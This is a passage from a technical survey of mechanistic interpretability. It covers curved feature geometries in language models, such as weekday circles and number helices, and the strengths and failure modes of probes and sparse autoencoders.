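No linear readout of this plane increases with the day number $k$ throughout the week. Such a readout would have to rise on all six steps from Monday to Sunday. Together with the step from Sunday back to Monday, these steps form seven arrows in evenly spaced directions. A linear readout rises only along arrows that point to one side of a line, and at most four of the seven can do so.

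"Two days later" is a rotation by $4\pi/7$:

$$\begin{pmatrix} -0.22 & -0.97 \\ 0.97 & -0.22 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix maps Tuesday to Thursday and works equally well for the other six days. A steering vector does not work for every day. The vector from Monday to Wednesday is $(-1.22, 0.97)$, and adding it to Tuesday gives $(-0.60, 1.76)$, which is almost twice as far from the center as the points on the circle and closer in angle to Wednesday than to Thursday.

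One weight matrix can thus shift every day by a fixed amount. If the text specifies the amount, the network has to combine two angles, and the standard formula for this contains products:

$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

### Days and months in language models

A two-dimensional feature may be only two one-dimensional features side by side. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) calls a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. For example, the latitude and longitude of place names might be independent, while dog breeds, with one direction per breed, would never be active together.

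Real data rarely satisfy either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close a feature comes to each. Their separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two coordinates over all rotations. Their mixture index is the largest share of active points that any affine readout places in a narrow band around zero. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

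A perfect weekday circle does well on the second measure because its mixture index is low. The seven days are the corners of a heptagon, and a line can pass through at most two of them, so the index is 2/7 if all days are equally common. By contrast, with a hundred equally common dog breeds, each with its own direction, the readout for one breed is zero on the other 99, and the index is 0.99.

Engels and colleagues looked for candidates using sparse autoencoders, which tend to cover a curve with many overlapping directions. They grouped latents with similar directions and scored 1,000 groups from GPT-2. The groups for days of the week, months of the year and years of the twentieth century all formed circles and ranked 9th, 28th and 15th by score, respectively. They do not know why they found so few other interpretable groups.

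The indices describe activations, so they can't show whether a model uses the circle. To test that, Engels and colleagues asked models questions such as what day is two days from Monday.

| Model | Weekday questions answered correctly (of 49) | Month questions answered correctly (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 has the circles and still fails, so having a circle is not enough to do the arithmetic.

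In the two larger models, Engels and colleagues replaced the point on the circle with that of another day or month and set the rest of the activation at that token to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the logits almost as much as copying the whole activation from a prompt with the other day. It usually worked better than copying only the five main components, but that comparison favours the circle because copying those components left any information about the old day in the rest of the activation. The experiment shows that the circle is sufficient when nothing else at that token identifies the day, but it gives less evidence about how much the model relies on the circle in an ordinary run.

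Engels and colleagues also moved the activation to points inside and outside the circle in Mistral. The model's top answer depended mainly on the point's angle. Activations for phrases such as "very early on Tuesday" were slightly towards Monday on the circle, as one would expect if the circle represents continuous time.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) finds that Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of one of the models above, adds months as ordinary numbers rather than rotating around this circle. To add six months to August, the model computes 6 + 8 = 14 in a base-10 number representation and converts 14 to February in later layers. It uses the same 28 MLP neurons for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary addition. The earlier interventions are compatible with this finding, because changing the starting month changes the answer under either method. They showed how the models represent the input,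 but not how the models compute the answer from it.

Training a model to improve the geometry of its features can also improve its answers. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to place the starting month and the number of months to add on ideal circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20. The training did not score the model's answers, yet accuracy on 1,074 month questions rose from 36.3 to 73.3 per cent, about as much as with ordinary fine-tuning. When they copied only the improved circle coordinates into the original model, accuracy reached just 37.3 per cent. Copying the 16 directions in which the two models' activations differed most recovered most of the gain. The gain evidently depended on changes that the training had made outside the circle coordinates.

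*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) finds that colours lie on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue changing around the bowl. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) finds that a model's estimates of numerical distributions lie on curved surfaces, and reports that linear descriptions are often inadequate even where a linear readout works locally.

The curve also matters for steering. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) found in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* that moving activations along the curve produced natural behaviour, while moving them in a straight line produced unnatural outputs. The heptagon suggests why. Halfway along the straight line from Monday to Thursday, the angle is correct, between Tuesday and Wednesday, but the radius is only 0.22. Such a weak weekday signal rarely if ever occurs in the model. The model's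 top answer might stay the same, as in the Mistral experiment, while the probabilities of the other answers change.

### Numbers on a helix

For whole numbers, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose a combination of a line and several circles. They model the activation on the token for a number $a$ as

$$h_a = C\,\big(a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\big)^{\top}$$

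with periods $T = 2, 5, 10, 100$ and a fitted matrix $C$. With a single period this is an ordinary helix. For $a = 27$, the period-10 circle has an angle of 252 degrees, which encodes the last digit, and the period-2 circle has an angle of 180 degrees, which encodes that 27 is odd. Adding 15 turns the period-10 angle by another 180 degrees. The result is 72 degrees, the angle for the last digit of 42.

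Kantamneni and Tegmark studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on sums $a + b$ of two numbers below 100, which the models answered correctly 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 per cent of the time, respectively. To test the helix in GPT-J, they ran a prompt whose first number was not $a$, replaced the activation on that number with the fitted helix point for $a$, and measured how much the logit of the correct answer to $a + b$ rose. At the best layer, the true activation for $a$ raised it by 8.34, the nine-term helix by 7.21, the first nine principal components by 6.13, and a nine-term polynomial in $a$ by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the helix's success is not merely due to having many free parameters.

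The fit still achieved 6.83 without its linear term, so most of the effect on addition came from the circles. The helix did worse than the principal components when the model had to divide by 5, multiply by 1.5 or solve $x - a = 0$, so it does not completely describe numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that turns the helices for $a$ and $b$ into one for $a + b$, though they suspect it uses trigonometric identities.

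In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) studied the same three models, this time on multiplication as well as addition. They compared how well a line, a circle, a helix and other named shapes explained the activations, penalizing unused flexibility. In all 338 comparisons with a clear winner, the best shape was either a torus, which combines two circles with different periods, or a "ribbon", a helix whose radius changes with the value.

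Kumar and colleagues then asked whether each shape belongs to the probed quantity or to a related one. In 23 × 17 = 391, the last digit of the answer follows from 3 × 7 = 21, so a circle for the last digit might come from a representation of 21. They removed the directions of such related quantities and fitted the shapes again. They tested 1,330 combinations of model, task, layer, quantity and preprocessing, and in 81 per cent of them the evidence for the shape did not grow after the removal. They call these shapes inherited.

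Only 46 combinations passed all the tests, which also covered decodability and an effect on the output. That figure is less damning than it sounds, because a quantity fully determined by a related one always counts as inherited under this method, and inherited shapes affected the output about as often as the others. The result does undermine the practice of naming a circle after whatever quantity was used to colour the plot. Similar caution applies to other counting features, such as position within a line of text, which *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) investigates.

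### Information in the length of a vector

The standard example of a magnitude code comes from recurrent networks, an older design that carries a single vector forward and updates it at each token. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained such networks to read up to nine random tokens and repeat them.

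The smallest networks gave each token the same direction wherever it occurred and used its scale to mark the position. In simplified form, the sequence "a, b, c" becomes

$$h = e_a + 0.1\,e_b + 0.01\,e_c$$

The largest component identifies "a" as the first token. The network outputs "a" and subtracts its component, which leaves the component for "b" as the largest. Csordás and colleagues call this layered arrangement an onion representation. No fixed subspace holds the second token, because every direction contains contributions from the tokens at all positions.

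The onion intervention swaps one token for another at the scale of its position. In networks with 48 and 64 units, it changed the output as intended in 83 and 87 per cent of cases respectively. Swapping linear subspaces for each position, or for each pair of neighbouring tokens, worked in at most 1 per cent of cases. In networks with 512 or 1,024 units, swapping separate subspaces for each position worked in at least 91 per cent of cases. The onion intervention also worked in these larger networks, so its success alone doesn't prove that a network relies on an onion representation.

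Csordás and colleagues suspected that transformers could learn such codes but did not test this. One obstacle is layer normalisation, which removes most information about a vector's overall length. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026), linear probes did almost as well on activations rescaled to length one as on the originals. Probes given only the length performed close to chance for every concept tested, even in Gemma models, where lengths vary a lot.

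*Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) reports that equally large changes to a vector's direction and to its length damaged different abilities. Both findings can be right, because a longer vector changes direction less when a layer adds something to it, so length can affect later processing without encoding any concept. Neither result rules out an onion representation, which depends on the relative scale of components inside the vector, but there is no good evidence yet that language models use one.

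### Regions where the network is affine

A network of ReLU layers computes a single affine function across any region where the same neurons are on. For example, two neurons that read $x_1$ and $x_2$ divide the plane into four quadrants. Their outputs are $(x_1, x_2)$ where both are on, $(x_1, 0)$ where only the first is on, and so on. More neurons and layers divide the space into a huge number of many-sided regions called polytopes. A string of ones and zeros, with one digit for each neuron, identifies the region an activation belongs to.

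In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) suggest treating a group of neighbouring regions with similar affine maps as a feature, because directions can lose their meaning under scaling. When they scaled up an image classifier's hidden activation for a cougar, the direction stayed the same but the classifier's answer changed to "cheetah". The scaled activation had crossed into regions where different neurons were on.

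Their evidence for the proposal is mixed. Grouping GPT-2's activations by on/off pattern brought together tokens with related meanings, but ordinary directions in the same layer also had mostly consistent meanings. In the image classifier, region boundaries were slightly denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. They also expected dense boundaries to show where scaling changes the classifier's answer, but this was only partly true because many changes happened far from the origin, where boundaries were sparse. Black and colleagues were unsure whether the approach is worthwhile, since it replaces directions that are valid everywhere with ones that are valid only locally.

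Later work summarises each region by a vector. *GrokAlign* (2025) defines a region's centroid as the sum of the rows of its matrix. This centroid is unrelated to the average activation $c$ in the table. In the two-neuron example, the centroid is $(1, 1)$ where both neurons are on and $(1, 0)$ where only the first is. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) looks for linear structure among these centroids instead of among activations. As a network learned to classify points as inside or outside a polygon, its centroids gradually lined up. Lee and colleagues' table of representations lists two further cases, for handwritten digits in the image model DINOv2 and for the token "an" in GPT-2 Large.

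A polytope region describes how later layers process an activation, so even a perfect account of the polytopes would not show that the activation itself stores features nonlinearly.

### Can a curved feature count as linear?

Olah wrote his note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* in reply to an early version of the work by Engels and colleagues. His two conditions, addition and scaling, allow a linear feature to have several dimensions but restrict the shape of a curved one. The feature must include the whole ray from the origin through each point on the curve. Moving outwards along a ray must change the feature's intensity but not its meaning, so different meanings must lie at different angles.

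The weekday circle meets these conditions fairly well. Engels and colleagues found that the first principal component of their circular features acted as an intensity that set the circle's radius, so the shape resembles a cone. They accept that their features are linear in Olah's sense and dispute only that all features are one-dimensional. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* instead places such curves outside the linear representation hypothesis. This disagreement is largely about what "linear" means, because a weight matrix acts as predictably on a plane as on a line.

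One could still describe the circle as seven one-dimensional features, or as infinitely many, one for each ray. Olah suggests that continuity would be a reason to prefer a single feature, for instance if midnight on Tuesday lies between Tuesday and Wednesday. The small shifts for "very early" and "very late" are evidence of such continuity.

The helix meets the scaling condition only if we treat it as the sum of a line and four circles rather than as one feature. If we double the helix vector for 27, its linear part has the value for 54, but its circles still give the last digit as 7. The ribbon is harder to classify because its radius depends on the number, so the radius cannot be purely an intensity. The onion's tokens add, but it fails the scaling condition because scaling a token changes its position in the sequence.

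### What the next layer can compute in one step

Whether a feature is nonlinear depends on the coordinates. Take any quadratic readout, such as a product or a squared radius:

$$h^\top Q h = \sum_{i,j} Q_{ij}\, h_i h_j$$

A quadratic feature of an activation $h$ is not linear in $h$, but it is linear in the products $h_i h_j$. If we list these products in a longer vector, the feature is a direction in that vector's space. For an activation with 4,096 entries, the new vector has about 8.4 million. We can make any other nonlinear feature linear too, by adding its value as an extra coordinate. Calling a feature linear is therefore informative only if we limit which coordinates we can use.

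The network imposes such a limit because the next layer's weights act directly on the normalised residual stream. The layer cannot use a longer vector that exists only in a researcher's analysis. The relevant limit is how much the layer can compute from the stream in one step.

For the weekday circle, it can compute a great deal. Let one ReLU neuron detect each day, as in the Tuesday example. Adding up their outputs with weights 0 to 6 gives

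$$k = \sum_{j=0}^{6} j \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{h_j \cdot h - 0.623}{0.377}\right)$$

One MLP layer with seven neurons therefore recovers the day number, which no linear readout of the plane could do, without calculating an angle. Other output weights would give any other function of the day. The radius must stay close to 1, because at radius 2 the detectors for neighbouring days also respond.

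Products depend on the architecture. A finite layer of ReLU neurons can only approximate one, since its output consists of flat pieces and a product is curved. The gated MLPs in Llama models multiply two readouts. Their gate function $g(a) = a/(1 + e^{-a})$ satisfies $g(a) - g(-a) = a$, so two gated neurons can produce an exact product:

$$g(a)\,b - g(-a)\,b = ab$$

Attention scores also contain products of entries from the activations at two positions. Deciding whether an activation lies in a particular region generally takes two steps, finding each neuron's sign and then combining the signs.

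Earlier layers can make the next step easier by writing extra coordinates into the stream. Suppose the stream contains the weekday circle and two more circles, on which the days advance two and three times as fast. The three circles have six coordinates, so an affine readout has seven adjustable numbers, including the constant, to fit seven days. Every function of the day, including the day number, then has an exact affine readout. A plot of the first circle would look the same with or without the other two. Olah suspects that the dimensions such plots leave out, which look like noise, may be essential to the geometry.

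Garg and colleagues' notion of linear accessibility needs a counterpart for nonlinear features that allows a wider choice of readouts. After finding that a model represents the weekday as an angle in a plane, one still has to identify which later component reads that plane and which function of the day it computes. For months, Llama-3.1-8B appears to convert the angle to an ordinary number, which one would not have guessed from a picture of the circle.

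## How are features found, and which ones do the methods miss?

Researchers have to estimate the read and write directions of features in a trained model. If they already have a property in mind, they can fit a probe. Otherwise, they can train a sparse autoencoder on unlabelled activations, assuming that each activation is a sum of a few directions. Other methods drop this assumption and look for groups of neurons or curved surfaces.

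### Probes for a named property

To find a direction for French, a researcher collects texts, labels each one $y = 1$ if it is in French and $y = 0$ otherwise, and records the model's activation $h$ for each. The researcher then fits a linear probe by choosing the direction $r$ and constant $b$ for which $r \cdot h + b$ best predicts $y$, and checks its predictions on texts left out of the fit.

An even simpler method subtracts two averages:

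$$w = \mathbb{E}[h \mid y = 1] - \mathbb{E}[h \mid y = 0]$$

The result is closer to a write direction. This method misses any property that leaves the average unchanged. Suppose one coordinate is 0 for texts without the property, and is $-1$ or $+1$ equally often for texts with it. Both averages are 0, so the best affine prediction is a constant, even though a probe that uses the square of the coordinate would be right every time.

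Probes find only properties that somebody thought to name, and they can succeed even if the network never learned the property. Shi and colleagues cite a probe on a chess transformer with random weights that predicted castling rights with a score of 0.89. Castling rights correlate with the move number and the game's notation, so the probe did not need a representation of the board.

A successful probe can also identify something that hardly matters to the network. In 2023, Wes Gurnee and colleagues restricted probes to a few neurons and found individual neurons that detect French text. Removing one such neuron raised the loss by 8 per cent in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2 per cent in one with 6.9 billion.

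### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which turns an activation into a long list of latent values, and a decoder, which turns the list back into an activation:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Uh + b), \qquad \hat{h} = Dz + c$$

Each row of $U$ is a candidate read direction, and each column of $D$ is a candidate write direction, usually of length one. There are typically many more latents than dimensions. Training adjusts $U$, $D$, $b$ and $c$ to minimise

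$$\mathbb{E}_h\Big[ \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \Big]$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises large latent values and pushes most of them to zero.

In the triangle code from earlier, which has three features in two dimensions, suppose the rows of $U$ and the columns of $D$ are both the three feature directions, and $b$ and $c$ are zero. With only feature 1 active, at value $t$, the ReLU again gives the exact reading $(t, 0, 0)$. Training would make this reading slightly too small, because the penalty increases with $z_1$. The sum $(t - z_1)^2 + \lambda z_1$ is smallest at $z_1 = t - \lambda/2$, so with $\lambda = 0.2$ a feature of value 1 is read as 0.9.

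Later designs avoid this shrinkage. TopK autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest latents on each input. BatchTopK autoencoders fix the average number of active latents across a batch of inputs, and JumpReLU autoencoders learn a separate threshold for each latent. Matryoshka autoencoders also require the first latents in the list to reconstruct the activation without the rest, which encourages general latents to come first.

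Training does not label the latents with meanings, so researchers usually show a language model the texts that activate a latent most and ask it for a description. Another model then uses the description to predict which other texts activate the latent, and the accuracy of these predictions is the latent's automatic interpretability score.

OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4, and Anthropic trained one with 34 million on Claude 3 Sonnet, though only about 12 million of those were ever active. These numbers are not feature counts. The Gemma Scope paper, which presents a public collection of more than 400 autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, warns that many latents probably overlap.

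### Neuron groups and quadratic surfaces

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, assume that a feature is a small group of neurons that become active together. They collect the neuron activations of one MLP layer in a matrix $A$, with one row per neuron and one column per token, and look for two smaller matrices such that

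$$A \approx ZY, \qquad Y \ge 0$$

Each column $z_i$ of $Z$ is a feature. The method keeps only the largest entries of each column, so each feature involves few neurons. The matrix $Y$ gives the strength of each feature on each token, so it is easy to look up the texts a feature came from. Multiplying $z_i$ by the MLP's output weights $W_2$ gives the feature's write direction in the residual stream, $W_2 z_i$.

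More than three quarters of these features responded more strongly to new sentences about their supposed concept than to neutral ones. Public sparse autoencoders did about as well. The features steered the models' text better than both sparse autoencoders and differences of averages. Features for different weekdays shared a core group of neurons, and each day also had some neurons of its own. The experiments used only 100 to 400 features per layer, and the method can only cover what one MLP's neurons express.

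Bilinear autoencoders use quadratic readouts, $h^\top B h$, as their latents. Dooms and Gauderis (2025) point out in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* that the activations that give such a latent the same value form a quadratic surface. For the weekday circle, setting $B = r_1 r_1^\top + r_2 r_2^\top$ gives the squared radius, which is 1 for every day of the week. One latent detects the whole circle, and the eigenvectors of $B$ give the plane in which to read the angle, but the latent's value alone cannot identify the day. Nor can any latent of this kind distinguish $h$ from $-h$, since both give the same value.

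*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) reports that combinations of such latents lower the reconstruction error in language models and that multidimensional shapes are very common. Autoencoders with different geometric assumptions found the same subspace, although their individual latents differed. *PolySAE* (2026) keeps the usual linear encoder but adds products of two and three latents to the decoder, so two features together can contribute a vector that neither contributes alone.

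### How latents tile a curve

An ordinary sparse autoencoder can also reconstruct the weekday circle, but may break the circle into pieces. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* models an activation as a sum of a few points, each on its own curve or surface, and compares two ways to encode such a curve.

One is capture, where a small, fixed group of latents spans the space that contains the curve. Take write directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ and a constant $c = (-1, -1)$. The latent values

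$$z_1 = 1 + \cos\theta, \qquad z_2 = 1 + \sin\theta$$

then reconstruct the point at every angle $\theta$, and they change smoothly as one moves around the circle.

The other is tiling, where each latent covers only a stretch of the curve. With one latent per day, the decoder can reconstruct all seven days exactly using one latent at a time. Capture usually needs two active latents, so a sparsity penalty can favour tiling.

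Both codes reconstruct the seven days perfectly, so a low reconstruction error does not show that the autoencoder has recovered the circle. Someone who inspects the tiling latents one by one finds a Monday detector and a Thursday detector, but no sign that the days form a cycle.

A theorem in the same work gives conditions under which good reconstruction does imply capture. If $k$ write directions span the curve's space and no two directions in the dictionary overlap by more than a bound below $1/(2k-1)$, an ideal sparse decoder will use that group. For a circle, $k = 2$ and the overlaps must stay below one third. However, Shi and colleagues note that the theorem assumes a spanning group, which did not appear in the measurements on language models, and a decoder that differs from the trained encoder.

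The researchers first tested autoencoders on 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices, in a space of 128 dimensions. The autoencoders captured the shapes best when about four latents were active. With fewer, the shapes shattered into parts captured by unrelated latents. With more, the shapes became diluted, with many redundant latents active at each point and no small group capturing a whole shape.

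They then trained five types of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and tried to reconstruct curves for concepts such as age, temperature and colour from as few latents as possible. The curves showed dilution, as the reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents had passed the number of dimensions each curve occupies. For calendar years, most autoencoders had some latents that responded to the last digit, activating every ten years, and others that responded to the decade.

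Grouping latents with similar write directions does not reliably recover a feature that is split across them. The two capturing latents above are at right angles, like two unrelated features. Among the tiling latents, Monday and Tuesday have a cosine of 0.62, but Monday and Thursday have one of $-0.90$. This may be one reason Engels and colleagues found so few interpretable groups when they grouped latents by direction.

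The alternative is to look at which latents are active together. Let $s_i$ be $+1$ if latent $i$ is active and $-1$ if not. The researchers fitted an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big( \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i g_i s_i \Big)$$

The numbers $g_i$ account for how often each latent is active, and $J_{ij}$ measures the remaining link between latents $i$ and $j$. Links should be positive between capturing latents, which are active together, and negative between latents that cover separate parts of a curve, which exclude each other. Dilution gives a mixture of positive and negative links.

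In a test on colours, weekdays and temperatures, these links separated the latents of the three concepts. So did a simpler measure, the probability that one latent is active given that another is, but similarity of direction did not. The test used only three latents per concept, which the researchers had chosen using labels. When they ran the method without labels, it found groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and an unexpected one for the degree of measurement error in scientific texts.

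Shi and colleagues point out that the standard interpretation of these links assumes that every pattern of active latents is possible. This is false for a TopK autoencoder, where exactly $k$ latents are always active.

### Tests with known answers

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders against known features in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, using artificial activations. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and added up about 20 of them to make each activation. To favor the autoencoders, they matched the settings to the data, with exactly 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones. They counted a direction as recovered if some latent's write direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

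When all features were equally common, three of the four autoencoder types explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 directions; BatchTopK, for example, found 3. The fourth type, TopK, found 99.9 per cent. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types explained 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the directions, nearly all of them among the most common, and the other three recovered 7 to 9 per cent.

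The artificial space had only 100 dimensions, so its features overlapped substantially. Two random directions there typically overlap by about 0.1, and 20 such overlaps with random signs add up to about 0.45, compared with feature values near 1. The same calculation for a stream with 4,096 dimensions gives 0.07, so failure here doesn't establish a similar failure rate in language models. But TopK's success with equally common features shows that the activations contained enough information to find the directions. The other autoencoders missed them even though they reconstructed the activations reasonably well.

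Board games offer a more natural test, because the rules determine the position after every move. In a 2024 study that Shi and colleagues describe, Adam Karvonen and colleagues trained autoencoders on transformers that had learned chess from move records, and evaluated them with two measures. Coverage measures how well single latents classify properties of the board. Board reconstruction measures how well the position can be reconstructed from latents that are at least 95 per cent precise on training games.

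| Method | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probes, trained transformer | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Best sparse autoencoders, trained transformer | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Sparse autoencoders, random transformer | 0.11 | 0.01 |

The autoencoders found many of the board's properties without any labels, but far fewer than linear probes could read. The comparison favours the probes in one respect, because researchers fitted each probe to the property it was tested on. Still, the probes' results show that the transformer did represent the properties the autoencoders missed.

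Even here, the board reconstruction score can be misleading. Autoencoders scored 0.52 at the first layer, where probes found little information about the board, but their score fell to 0.01 after the researchers excluded pieces still on their starting squares.

### Good scores from random networks

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares sparse autoencoders trained on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters to sparse autoencoders trained on copies of those models with random weights. For the largest model, latents from the trained and random versions had similar automatic interpretability scores. The scores fell to near chance when the researchers replaced each token's vector with new noise each time the token appeared.

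Latents from a random network can score well on interpretability because the network still receives the same vector whenever the same token occurs. A latent that responds only to the word "the" is easy to describe and can be found even if the network has learned nothing. Latents from random networks did tend to respond to only one or a few tokens. In the trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, but the interpretability score did not reflect this difference.

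Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score doesn't prove that a sparse autoencoder's latents reflect learned computation. They do not conclude that sparse autoencoders find nothing beyond what is in a random network. They tested one family of models on one dataset, and the gap between trained and random versions was larger for small models. The chess results show that a score based on known properties can clearly separate trained networks from random ones.

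Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and restricted the autoencoder instead. In one version, each write direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. This autoencoder had an automatic interpretability score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for a normally trained one. On a test of editing facts, such as changing Paris's country to Japan without changing its language, the restricted autoencoder scored 0.73 and the normal one 0.72.

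These write directions were not entirely random, however. At a cosine of 0.8, 36 per cent of a vector's squared length lies outside the starting direction, and training can set the direction of that part. With completely frozen write directions, the editing score was lower, at 0.57 to 0.62. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which frozen write directions did much worse than trained ones at controlling how GPT-2 chooses between names in a sentence. The scores are therefore weak evidence of whether a particular latent is a feature of the network, but more demanding tests do detect the effect of training.

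### Splitting, absorption and what is left over

The training objective itself causes some errors. One is splitting, where several latents share a single feature. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues summarise, generated points in 100 dimensions from two round clouds, so there were only two features to find. Over a wide range of penalties, a dictionary with 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary with two. Many latents can cover different parts of the same cloud, so a single active latent can come closer to each point. Finding many finely divided latents is therefore not evidence that the network itself makes such fine distinctions.

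Absorption leaves a gap in a latent that otherwise looks correct. Suppose feature 1 means "starts with S" and feature 2 means "the word is *short*", with write directions $w_1$ and $w_2$ at right angles and of length one. The activation is $w_1$ for "sun" and $w_1 + w_2$ for "short". Two dictionaries reconstruct both words exactly:

| | Read directions | Write directions | Latents for "sun" | Latents for "short" |
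|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | $w_1,\ w_2$ | $w_1,\ w_2$ | $(1, 0)$ | $(1, 1)$ |
| Absorbing | $w_1 - w_2,\ w_2$ | $w_1,\ w_1 + w_2$ | $(1, 0)$ | $(0, 1)$ |

For "short", the penalty is 2 with the correct dictionary and 1 with the absorbing one. If we rescale the write direction $w_1 + w_2$ to length one, the absorbing dictionary's penalty rises to about 1.41, which is still lower. In the absorbing dictionary, the first latent means "starts with S, unless the word is *short*", but the examples that activate it most would not show the exception.

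David Chanin and colleagues found this case in Gemma-2-2B. A latent for words starting with S did not activate on "short", and a latent for "short" supplied the first-letter information instead. In one comparison, Matryoshka training cut the rate of such absorption from 0.49 to 0.05 but lowered explained variance by two percentage points.

The residual is the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, $h - \hat{h}$. Suppose an autoencoder represents the weekday circle with one latent per day, and only one latent can be active at a time. Midnight between Monday and Tuesday is half a step from the nearest write direction, so its residual is $\sin(\pi/7) \approx 0.43$ times as long as the activation. The residual's squared length is then 19 per cent of the activation's. With 14 evenly spaced latents, the worst case is 5 per cent. Adding latents reduces the error further,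 but no finite number can remove it everywhere on the circle while only one is active at a time.

Real residuals also shrink slowly. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted the unexplained share of the variance with the formula

$$0.186 + 2.708\, n^{-0.317}$$

where $n$ is the number of latents. It gives 31 per cent for 16,000 latents and 22 per cent for a million. The limit of 18.6 per cent is an extrapolation, so it doesn't prove that some of the activation is beyond any sparse autoencoder.

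Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, connect the slow improvement to the geometry of the activations. Across 844 autoencoders covering all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models, this geometry predicted how much a layer gains from more latents. In experiments with 150 artificial shapes, the number of dimensions governed how fast the error fell, and curvature the error at the largest autoencoder size.

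The size of a residual doesn't show how much it matters to the model's output. Dan Braun and colleagues found that an ordinary autoencoder used 593 latents for a cluster around a high-variance direction that barely affected the output after the first token. An autoencoder trained to preserve the model's predictions and later activations used two latents for the same cluster. Researchers who trace computations therefore often keep the residual in the trace as an "error node".

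### The case for sparse autoencoders

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* argues that many of the negative results come from reading latents one at a time. If a curve can be tiled in many ways, two training runs can learn different latents that both represent it correctly. In the paper's experiments, the write directions of different autoencoders matched poorly, but their latents agreed much better on points from the same curve. Steering with one latent can also push the activation off the curve.

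This defence explains some of the instability but not the failures on artificial data, because the true features in that data were straight directions. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of how people evaluate sparse autoencoders, not a rejection of the method. Their TopK result supports this reading, though it also shows how much can depend on the design.

An ordinary probe is usually the better tool for finding a property that someone can name and label. A 2025 comparison tested probes under scarce data, unbalanced classes, noisy labels and shifts in the inputs. In each setting, logistic regression on the activations beat probes on sparse autoencoder latents on average. Sparse autoencoders are more useful when nobody knows what to look for. For example, latents suggested that Llama-3.1-8B might represent the degree of measurement error in scientific texts, a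 property for which no one had prepared labels beforehand.

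## How are features in the same layer related to one another?

Features in the same layer can be related in at least four ways, which people often confuse. Their directions can overlap. They can be active on the same inputs. One can imply or exclude the other, as "dog" implies "mammal". Finally, in a relation called binding, one can describe the object the other names, as "red" describes the cube in a picture of a red cube and a blue ball.

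| Relation between features $i$ and $j$ | How to measure it | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap | $G_{ij} = w_i \cdot w_j$ | The coordinates of the activation space |
| Co-activation | Inputs where both are active, divided by inputs where at least one is | The dataset and the threshold for "active" |
| Implication or exclusion | Whether any input has $i$ active without $j$, or both active | The dataset and the threshold for "active" |
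| Binding | Whether the activation changes when two objects swap properties | The pairs of inputs compared |

The Gram matrix $G$ contains the dot products between all pairs of write directions. The fraction in the second row is the Jaccard index, which is 1 if two features are always active together and 0 if they never are.

### Overlap and co-activation

Two features can have orthogonal directions and still always fire together. Let $w_1 = (1, 0)$ and $w_2 = (0, 1)$, and take four inputs:

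| Input | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | $(2, 1)$ |
| B | 0 | 0 | $(0, 0)$ |
| C | 1 | 3 | $(1, 3)$ |
| D | 0 | 0 | $(0, 0)$ |

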